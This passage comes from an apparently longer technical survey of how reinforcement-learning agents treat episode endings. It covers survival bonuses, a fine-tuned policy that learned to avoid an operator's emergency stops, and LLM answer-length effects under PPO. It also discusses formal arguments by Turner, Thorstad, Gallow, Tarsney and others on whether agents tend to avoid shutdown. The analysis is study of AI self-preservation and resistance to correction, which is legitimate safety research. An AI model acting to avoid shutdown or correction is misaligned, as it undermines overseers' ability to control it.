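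The result was the opposite on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward formula and no special treatment of episode endings, the agent completely failed to recover the demonstrated behavior, even from 600 demonstrations.

Their repair was to stop assuming that the end is worth 0. They added an explicit absorbing state to the recorded episodes, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it like any other state. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator sees the expert in the absorbing state often and can reward the agent for getting there. The value of ending then includes γ/(1 − γ) times the learned reward, which is 99 times that reward at γ = 0.99. (Inserting this sum directly was less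 stable in practice than learning it step by step.)

The repair would also remove the agent's incentive to stay upright in the Hopper experiment when the discriminator is untrained. If the discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 in the absorbing state too, every policy collects the same total. This is the constant shift from the previous section, applied to every state including the absorbing one.

With the full method, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. But the published algorithm uses the third formula, so the change of formula, as well as the absorbing state, may have contributed to the improvement over the failed run.

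The example later became a standard check. *DERAIL* adapts it into two tasks in which an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method biased toward ending episodes does badly in the +1 task and well in the −1 task, so running both exposes a bias that would not be visible in the −1 task alone.

### Paying a simulated walker to stay upright

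Researchers who train simulated walkers often add a survival bonus. In the standard tasks, as *Hyper* (2024) describes them, a robot has up to 1000 steps to move forward as fast as it can, and a fall ends the episode. At each step it receives a reward proportional to its speed, plus a constant "healthy reward" for not having fallen.

The per-step bonus exists because early attempts at walking mostly end in a fall, but it also rewards standing still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), a method that searches directly over a policy's parameters produced robots that stood in place for a thousand steps. Subtracting the bonus during training fixed this. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behavior and the same fix for a simulated humanoid with a bonus of 5 per step. At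 that rate, standing still for 1000 steps earns 5000 points.

Removing the bonus does not always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker trained with TD3, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. The test scores excluded the bonus to keep the comparison fair. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 clearly did best. The walker with no bonus fell forward and struggled to find even a basic gait, and the one with a bonus of 5 stood still.

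Standing still was probably not the best available policy in any of these cases, since a robot that walks without falling collects the same bonus plus the reward for speed. But a robot that is only starting to walk falls often, and each fall forfeits the rest of the bonus. The learner settles on standing because the policies between standing and walking well are worse than either. This is the reverse of the wolf's problem, because here a weak learner prolongs the episode.

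Survival bonuses remain in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training robots to move using recordings of human motion, includes a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### An emergency stop that the policy learned to avoid

The case closest to shutdown by an operator appears in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026). An expert watches a policy that has already learned a task and triggers an emergency stop when something goes wrong. The researchers then fine-tune the policy, using these interventions as the training signal and also rewarding it for staying close to its earlier behavior.

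When each stop was treated as a real termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else. The extra reward from interventions was fixed at zero in this version, so nothing explicitly penalized a stop. The intervention rate still fell, and the success rate collapsed. A stopped policy could no longer collect the other rewards, and this loss outweighed the incentives meant to keep it on task. Treating the stop as a time-out fixed the problem, because training then still counts the value of the state that would have come next.

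This is resistance to shutdown in one sense, because the policy changed its behavior to prevent being stopped even though nobody had assigned a penalty to it. The experiment is good evidence that learners respond to the reward they lose when an episode ends, even when that loss is implicit. It gives no evidence that the policy represents its own shutdown or cares about it. Training makes actions that tend to precede a stop less likely, whether or not the policy has a concept of a stop. A different experiment would be needed to test whether the policy would disable an off switch it had never encountered in training.

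*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses the same incentive deliberately. An outside observer keeps a running total of penalties for behavior it dislikes and becomes more inclined to stop the agent as the total grows. A stopped agent goes to an absorbing state with a reward of 0 until the end of the episode. The agent never sees the penalties, so it has to infer from the stops what the observer dislikes. This is safe only if behaving well is the easiest way to avoid being stopped. The 2026 experiment suggests that this condition may not hold, because its policy reduced the number of stops but got worse at the task.

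### Survival without a reward for it

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports agents that stayed upright longer even though their rewards gave them no reason to. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and can't try anything new. Li and colleagues replaced the true rewards in such collections with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

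On the Hopper task, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that had produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot from falling for longer, even though negated rewards should have taught them to do the opposite of the task.

Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of two causes. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead to situations the data does not cover, so the agent prefers paths along which the recordings continue. Second, recordings in the Hopper data stop when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore avoids falling.

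They tested this explanation on data without the second cause. In the HalfCheetah task, every recorded episode lasts exactly 1000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. In most cases, agents trained there with wrong rewards did at best about as well as the policies that had produced the data. The effect was also weaker when the data came from many different policies, because agents then had more ways, good and bad, to stay within the data. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the two provably pessimistic algorithms showed the effect most reliably.

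When Li and colleagues trained agents with wrong rewards on Hopper and a similar walking task, they removed the final transitions into a fall from the data, so the agents never learned that falling leads to a state worth 0. If they had, negated rewards might have made them prefer to fall, as Irpan's agent preferred to leave the room. The experiment doesn't show which of the two pressures would have been stronger.

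The name "survival instinct" also suggests more than the results support. Li and colleagues ran similar experiments on robot-arm tasks in which the goal is to finish quickly. The recordings marked successes as real endings, which the algorithm treats as states the agent can safely occupy forever, and cut off failures after 500 steps. The pessimistic agents often learned to succeed, and so to finish, even under random or negated rewards, although the long failed episodes had higher total rewards. The agents stay on paths found in the data, which may mean running on or finishing early, depending on how the person who collected the data recorded the endings.

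### Answer length in language models

A language model that reasons through a math problem before answering also controls when its episode ends. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and the model finishes by producing a special end token. When developers train such models with reinforcement learning, they usually give a single reward after the last token, based on whether the answer is correct.

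Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a negative final reward leads to longer answers and a positive one to shorter answers. This is the reverse of what happened to the wolf, whose losses grew every second, whereas a single penalty at the end doesn't grow with time.

Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 when training language models, so the penalty for a wrong answer does not shrink as the answer gets longer. A reward of −0.5 gives a return of −0.5 whether the answer takes 100 tokens or 10,000, and an ideal maximizer would be indifferent to length. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the pressure toward longer answers to the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse.

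Their derivation starts with the surprise at the end of an answer, R, which is the final reward minus the value the model's value network predicted just before. PPO passes part of this surprise back to earlier tokens, multiplied by a factor λ for each step back, so the last token gets R, the one before it λR, then λ²R, and so on. For a long answer these shares sum to about R/(1 − λ). PPO then averages over all T tokens, and the quantity it minimizes, the loss, has the opposite sign:

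$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

plus an error term that stays bounded as answers get longer. With the usual λ of 0.95, the loss is −20R/T. A wrong answer with R = −0.5 has a loss of 0.01 at 1000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so the longer one looks better. A right answer with R = 1 has a loss of −0.02 at 1000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000, so the shorter one does.

The formula's implications for the model's behavior are less certain than the formula itself, because PPO adjusts token probabilities and can't choose T directly. A more direct argument for the same conclusion is that most of the penalty for a wrong answer falls on the last few dozen tokens, including the end token, so training makes the model less likely to stop there. The theorem also assumes that R has the same sign as the reward. If a model always gets a reward of −0.5 and its value network learns to predict exactly that,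 R is zero and the pressure to prolong the answer disappears.

To test the effect, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. They then used three sets of four competition problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, and its answers became shorter as accuracy rose.

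This suggests that a model's answers can be shortened with little extra training, by finishing on a few problems that it can sometimes solve. Fatemi and colleagues did this with eight problems for two models, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1.5B model (%) | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model (%) | Tokens, 7B model |
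|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4842 → 1965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3718 → 2041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7847 → 2936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5674 → 3220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one, and average accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy fell slightly on all three math benchmarks, but a large gain on the multiple-choice science questions of MMLU-STEM more than offset this. Fatemi and colleagues picked the versions of the models that gave short answers at reasonable accuracy, so the table shows what the method can do rather than its typical results. Both models are small, and the results may not hold for today's largest ones.

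Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a second algorithm, makes it even harder to interpret answer length as a preference. It scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, they all score the same, so the reward has no effect and only a penalty for drifting away from the original model still shapes training. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four unsolvable olympiad problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur less of that penalty. The other algorithm had taught the model to give very long answers, though it had nothing to gain from either change in length.

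Two groups of researchers agree that below-average answers push models toward longer answers in GRPO, but they disagree about the cause and how to fix it. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by an answer's length favors long wrong answers, and proposed removing the division. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the sum being divided also grows with length, and offer a different proof, in which a below-average answer makes the end token less likely.

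Other researchers explicitly include length in the objective. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) optimizes for short answers only on problems where every sampled answer is correct. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method whose reward falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for incorrect ones. The method thus deliberately rewards the pattern that Fatemi and colleagues found in PPO. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets γ below 1, so a correct answer is worth more the sooner it comes, and the preference for ending early is part of the return. Fatemi and colleagues advise against this, saying it can make training worse, and recommend adjusting λ instead.

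### Stopping as a training aid

An agent may also stop early because its trainer wants better data. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) observe that standard agents have to play out every episode, even one that has already gone wrong in a familiar way. This wastes time and fills the agent's memory with poor examples. Their method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), ends such episodes early and starts new ones.

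At each step, LEAST compares the agent's current estimate of future reward with a threshold, the median estimate at the same step in recent episodes, and stops the episode if the current estimate is lower. It adjusts the threshold according to how much there is still to learn. If the median is 50 and the current estimate is 45, the unadjusted rule would stop the episode. But if the learning signal at that step is twice its usual size, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar, the threshold drops to 25 and the episode continues.

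In mazes with long dead-end branches, an ordinary agent's performance dropped to about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer, while the performance of an agent with LEAST stayed nearly constant. LEAST also improved the final scores of three standard algorithms on simulated walking and running. On one task in which the agent worked from images, the agent learned about 30% faster with LEAST.

Liu and colleagues describe the ordinary agent as falling for the sunk cost fallacy, the human habit of continuing because one has already invested so much. The comparison is loose, since the ordinary agent has no option to stop. LEAST doesn't give the policy an incentive to stop either, because the policy receives no reward for stopping and the rule that triggers a stop sits outside it. That rule compares episodes with one another, so it would make the same cuts if adding a constant to every reward raised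 all the estimates equally and the learning signal were at its usual level. After a cut, the agent restarts the task and sometimes returns to the same dead end, so Liu and colleagues add more randomness to its actions when early stops become frequent. They also found that LEAST can make results vary more from run to run.

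## One shutdown state against many alternatives

In the cases so far, agents sought or avoided the end of an episode because of its value relative to continuing. Turner and colleagues study a model that gives shutdown no built-in disadvantage in value. Its reward varies from one reward function to the next, just as every other state's does. They prove that most reward functions still favor avoiding shutdown when the agent cares only about the long run, because being off is one way to end up, while staying on leads to several.

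### A junction with three exits

The main example is a small map with eight states. An agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, and each of the others leads to a room that the agent cannot leave. Each room has an entrance state, which the agent only passes through, and two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either inner state forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of them, and can keep visiting the other only by alternating between the two.

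A state is a *1-cycle* if some action taken there is certain to lead straight back to it. The map has four 1-cycles: the shutdown state, one state on the left and two on the right. The shutdown state is also terminal, since every action there leads back to it.

To compare exits before anyone has chosen a reward function, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists the discounted number of steps the agent spends in each state. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

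$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}],$$

where e is a list with a 1 for the state occupied at time t and a 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.9, a robot that shuts down at once has 1 visit to the junction and 9 to the shutdown state. A robot that goes right and settles in an inner state has 1 visit to the junction, 0.9 to the entrance and 8.1 to the inner state. Both lists add up to 10. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the products gives the policy's value.

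The map alone therefore determines which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines which is best. From the shutdown state, only one distribution is available, whatever the robot does. The proofs can ignore some of the others. For example, alternating between the two right-hand states is never strictly better than staying in the better one.

### What "most reward functions" means

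There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values among the states. These permutations form its *orbit*.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or escape and finish with a cherry or an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

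One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favor the first as favor the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. A reward function that gives a very high reward for being off counts as one vote, but so does each version of it that gives the same reward for being in a different state instead.

Take the reward function that gives 1 in the shutdown state and 0 in the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each state that could receive the 1. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, it prefers shutdown in one case and a room in four. In the remaining three, the 1 goes to the junction or an entrance, where the robot can't stay, so all exits are equally good.

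"At least as many" permits a tie, so the definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most". The theorems add conditions that guarantee that some cases are not ties. The definition also weights all permutations equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

### From resting places to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown for agents that maximize average reward. Temporary rewards don't affect this average, so only where the agent settles matters. If the agent can settle in a given 1-cycle and in at least one other, most reward functions make it optimal to end up outside the given one. If it can also settle in a third 1-cycle, the advantage of ending up elsewhere is strict.

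The corollary applies to every 1-cycle, including shutdown. For example, a robot that can idle anywhere in a building tends not to settle in the exact center of one particular room, though it may still cross that spot on its way elsewhere.

A terminal state is different because a robot that enters it can never leave. The robot can end up elsewhere only by never entering, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown completely. This depends on the assumption that shutdown is absorbing. If the robot could be off for a while and then resume, the corollary would not imply that these policies tend to avoid being off.

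If the eight rewards on the map are independent draws from a uniform distribution, shutdown is the best option about 23.5% of the time. The figure would be exactly 25% if the four 1-cycles were the only options, but going back and forth in the left-hand room is occasionally better than any of them.

Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to a fuller version of Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but drop the usual score, so any configuration can have any reward. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. In their example, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of states where the player can remain. Not going left is therefore better under most reward functions.

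But some of the other states where Pac-Man can end up may also be "game over" screens, reached by dying somewhere else. The result shows that he tends to avoid this particular death now, not that he tends to live forever. The two are easy to confuse when the model has only one shutdown state.

The "power" in the title of their paper is a formal quantity, roughly the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from a given state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 for the shutdown state, where the agent gets a single draw, and 2/3 for an inner state on the right, where it can choose the larger of two draws. Optimal policies don't always lead to the state with more power. In one of their examples, a route with power 3/4 is optimal only a third of the time and a route with power 2/3 is optimal the rest of the time,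 because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

### Number of options and value of shutdown

The earlier robot with nine possible jobs, for which shutdown was best one time in ten, is one case of a simpler model. Let the robot maximize average reward and either shut down or settle in any of n other resting states, with all n + 1 rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown is then best with probability

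$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With three alternatives this is 25%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

If the reward for shutdown is fixed at d and only the other n rewards vary, shutdown is best when all n fall below d. If each does so independently with probability F(d), shutdown is best with probability F(d)ⁿ. For n = 3, this probability is 12.5% when d = 0 and the other rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and 72.9% when d = 0.9 and they are uniform between 0 and 1.

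| Reward for shutdown | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies like the others | 50% | 25% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Fixed at 0, others from −1 to 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Fixed at 0.9, others from 0 to 1 | 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 1.5% |

When n = 3, shutdown is best only half as often in the second row as in the first, even though its fixed reward of 0 is exactly average for that range. The best of several random draws is usually well above average. Shutdown can sometimes score that high if its reward also varies, but not if it is fixed at 0. A modeler who fixes shutdown at a "neutral" zero and lets the other rewards vary therefore makes shutdown avoidance more common than it is in Turner and colleagues' argument.

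In the third row, shutdown's high value makes it likely to be optimal when there are few alternatives but not when there are many. To keep shutdown optimal half the time, the designer would have to set d at about 0.79 for three alternatives and 0.98 for forty. The number of alternatives is irrelevant only when d is 1, the top of the reward range.

### Why the discount factor matters

An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the reward of the next state. From the junction, it can move to the shutdown state or to one of the two entrances, so with independent rewards shutdown is best one time in three. The resting places inside the rooms don't affect its choice.

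Suppose that shutdown is available immediately, but the three other resting states lie at the end of a corridor that takes k steps to walk through. Every state, including each step of the corridor, has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma^k}{4}.$$

For a ten-step corridor, this is about 41% at γ = 0.9 and 27% at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 25% as γ approaches 1. The alternatives make shutdown less attractive only to the extent that the robot gives weight to the time when it will reach them.

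The corridor can even reverse the majority, so that more permutations of a reward function favor shutdown than oppose it. Take a reward function that gives −1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. If the −1 falls on any of the ten corridor states, the robot does better to shut down than to walk past it. If it falls on shutdown, the robot does better to walk. If it falls on one of the three resting states, the robot can settle in another and is indifferent between walking and shutting down. The robot therefore prefers shutdown under ten permutations and walking under one, for every γ below 1. Under average reward, a single penalty in the corridor doesn't affect the average, so the robot has a preference only when the −1 falls on shutdown, and it then prefers to walk.

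Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for every discount factor γ, but it requires the larger set of options to contain a step-by-step copy of the smaller one. The right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room. Neither room contains a copy of shutdown, because the robot can be off from the first step onward but can't settle in a room until the second. Turner and colleagues also prove that their measure of power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but they leave it to future work to connect what is optimal on average with what is optimal at a γ slightly below 1.

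### Agents that are not optimal

Very few real agents follow an optimal policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property, *retargetability*. They consider a decision procedure that has adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

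Their main theorem also bounds the size of the majority, which the earlier paper left open. If n different permutations each turn A-favoring settings into B-favoring ones, and no two of them produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many B-favoring settings as A-favoring ones. With one shutdown state and n alternatives, shutdown is therefore favored in at most 1 in n + 1 of the settings that favor either side, consistent with the calculation for independent rewards.

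Many procedures qualify, including a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Choosing an ending at random also qualifies, trivially, because two of the three Pac-Man endings involve escape. A procedure that always goes left does not qualify, because no setting changes what it does.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" examines Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that aims for the screen with the highest reward at step 1,000 leaves the room under most reward functions. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, whether they leave depends on how well they explore. DQN, an early algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward.

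An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can finish with a key from the first room or go further and get a sword. If each item has a different positive reward and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to keep their options open. They describe this as speculation.

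The theorem also depends heavily on what the settings are. Turner and Tadepalli consider the start of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions and dies unless he climbs down a ladder, so four of the five are fatal. If the settings assign rewards to actions, most settings lead to death. If they assign rewards to later outcomes, most settings favor the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over outcomes as both more worrying and more useful, since people want systems they can direct toward different results. They add that their conclusions are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable.

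### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the same style of counting can be made to favor shutdown. His example, the Dreamland problem, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each representing a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network.

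If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland, at any discount factor. If the agent can settle in any of m dream states or three states outside Dreamland, all with independent rewards, Dreamland is best with probability m/(m + 3), which is 25% for m = 1, 50% for m = 3 and 90% for m = 27.

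Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the threat has an easy technical fix, since designers could give every agent a Dreamland and tell it how to get there. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but argues that anyone who makes it gives up the counting argument. If replacing a single shutdown state with a large network doesn't change the agent's behavior, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence about whether the agent will avoid it.

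The second option is more plausible, and the arithmetic supports it. If all twenty-seven dream states share one reward, Dreamland is again best 25% of the time. The percentage depends on how many *independently valued* alternatives there are, which a map of states and actions doesn't show.

A defender can still save part of the argument. An agent with goals about the outside world would see little difference between one dream and another, since no dream affects anything outside. The futures available if it stays on can differ in ways that matter to such an agent. On this reply, shutdown counts as one option because it has one kind of effect on the world, not because the modeler chose to represent it as a single state. But this assumes that the agent values effects on the outside world. If its goal were mostly about its own internal activity, Dreamland really would offer more options.

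### Permuted rewards and actual agents

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the map. He describes an agent on Turner and colleagues' map that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to both inner states on the left, 1 to both inner states on the right and 0 to the rest. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping two of the values can make it prefer either room instead, and under average reward, shutdown is strictly best in only about 19% of all permutations. But the agent acts on the values it has, so Thorstad calls its behavior under the other 81% "motivationally inert".

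Thorstad uses an analogy to answer the natural reply that the permutations describe agents developers could easily have built instead, which would make an agent with shutdown-seeking values a lucky accident. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he also considers blackmailing and murdering her, most permutations of his values favor a crime. It doesn't follow that he came close to being a criminal, or that he comes closer with each new crime he thinks of. How easily an agent could have had other values depends on how it acquired the ones it has, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning or training.

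This objection seems correct as far as it goes, and Turner and colleagues anticipate part of it. They write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They worry that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't lead to bad behavior. The theorem does support the weaker claim that a designer can't assume an agent will accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

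Turner and colleagues sometimes go further. They write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, but they also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes the theorems as suggesting that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with human ones. Going from "most permutations" to "very probably" requires treating the permutations as roughly equally likely, and the theorems do not show that they are.

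Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent could use its options to save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1.

### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent named Sia has desires sampled randomly from all possible desires. He counts a type of act as a convergent means if Sia has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing it from n available acts. This is a weak standard, since an act can meet it and still be unlikely to be chosen.

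Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival as such, which he distinguishes from having more choices later, though the two may coincide in a particular decision. For instance, an agent that stays on but can do only one job has survived, but it has no more choices than an agent that is off.

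A small change to the example with three alternatives reconciles this with Turner and colleagues, whom it may seem to contradict. Having many possible futures makes an agent avoid shutdown only if it can choose among them. Suppose that when the robot stays on, a random device picks which of the three resting states it ends up in. The robot then compares the reward for shutdown with the average of the other three. If all four rewards are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, shutdown is better exactly half the time, compared with 25% when the robot can choose for itself. If the robot's choice takes effect only half the time and the device picks the rest of the time, the figure for uniform rewards is 37.5%.

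The bias against chance has a similar explanation. Suppose Sia has three acts. One has a guaranteed outcome, and the other two are coin flips between separate pairs of outcomes. Her values for the outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution. A coin flip's expected value is the average of two draws, so it is less often very high or very low. The act with the guaranteed outcome is best about 37% of the time, and each coin flip about 32%.

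The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow noted that one bias favors acts that lead to more choices, because more plans begin with them, while another disfavors them, because their results are harder to predict. He said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given case. This conflict doesn't arise in Turner and colleagues' map, because the robot can plan its whole route in advance and knows exactly where each step leads.

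Gallow also distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the effort to him. The same distinction applies to avoiding shutdown. Suppose that resisting shutdown permanently reduces the robot's reward by 0.2 per step, perhaps because it has to keep guarding its off switch. With three alternatives and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is then best about 45% of the time instead of 25%. Under average reward, a one-time loss of any size would make no difference, since one step out of infinitely many doesn't affect the average. An average-optimal agent with a better alternative to shutdown would therefore accept any such loss to avoid being turned off, which is another reason not to apply that result directly to agents that discount future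 rewards.

### An argument that does not count states

The best reply to these critics is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney uses decision trees that end in final outcomes, and describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability. An agent with a larger set of lotteries has more power.

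Tarsney assumes very little about the agent's goals. The agent's utility function is random, no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility, no range of utility functions is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Unlike in Gallow's model, the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. But Tarsney's model treats every pair of outcomes alike, so similar outcomes are no more likely than others to have similar utilities.

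If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent that breaks ties at random is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the larger set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the first position with probability 1.

Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery over outcomes remains. With some idealization, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival keeps that option and usually adds others. Suppose that three outcomes each have a one-third chance if the agent is destroyed, and that if it survives, it could shift a few percentage points from any outcome to any other. Whatever it prefers, it can shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it prefers to survive. It would even accept a small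 enough risk of a bad outcome to do so.

This avoids the Dreamland problem because the argument depends on whether one set contains the other, not on how many states there are. Splitting "off" into a thousand versions would not change the result unless the agent's goals distinguished between them.

Survival is preferred with probability 1 here, but only with probability n/(n + 1) in the earlier example, because the two models differ in how they assign value to being off. Turner and colleagues give the shutdown state its own reward, which can be the highest of all. Tarsney's agent cares about outcomes in the world, and Tarsney assumes that it could produce the same outcomes as shutdown by staying on and doing nothing. The argument fails for an agent that values *being off*, or values people's success in turning it off, because the agent can't get either by sitting idle.

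Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose, which limits any argument of this kind. For example, an agent facing three possible outcomes might have to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome succeeds with probability 1 using the first ability and 4/5 using the second. An agent that only wants one particular outcome succeeds with probability 1/2 using the first and 3/5 using the second. Which ability more agents choose therefore depends on which type of agent is more common.

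Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world with many competing powers. He does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

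## Whether the counting result predicts what trained systems do

Turner and colleagues count reward functions without considering which ones training would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to address this by counting only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. They prove that most of these goals still favor avoiding shutdown in a situation the agent has never encountered.

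### Goals that fit the training data

An agent in training visits some states and never reaches others. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training, which they represent as a reward function. This function must make the agent's behavior in training optimal, but it can differ from the one its trainers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains all the reward functions that meet this condition.

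One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action leads with certainty to shutdown, a terminal state, and the others lead to further states. The agent visited none of these states in training, so the training data doesn't constrain their rewards. Reassigning the rewards among them produces another goal that fits the data equally well.

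This last step also seems to require that the agent could not reach the new states during training. If it could have entered one and didn't, a goal that puts a huge reward there would no longer fit its behavior.

### Swapping two rewards

A *recurrent state* is one that the agent can be certain of returning to again and again under some policy. The simplest example is a room where a robot can stay. For a policy that heads for such a state s and keeps returning to it, the discounted number of visits is

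$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s)\right].$$

The shutdown state pays only once in this model, so its count is 1.

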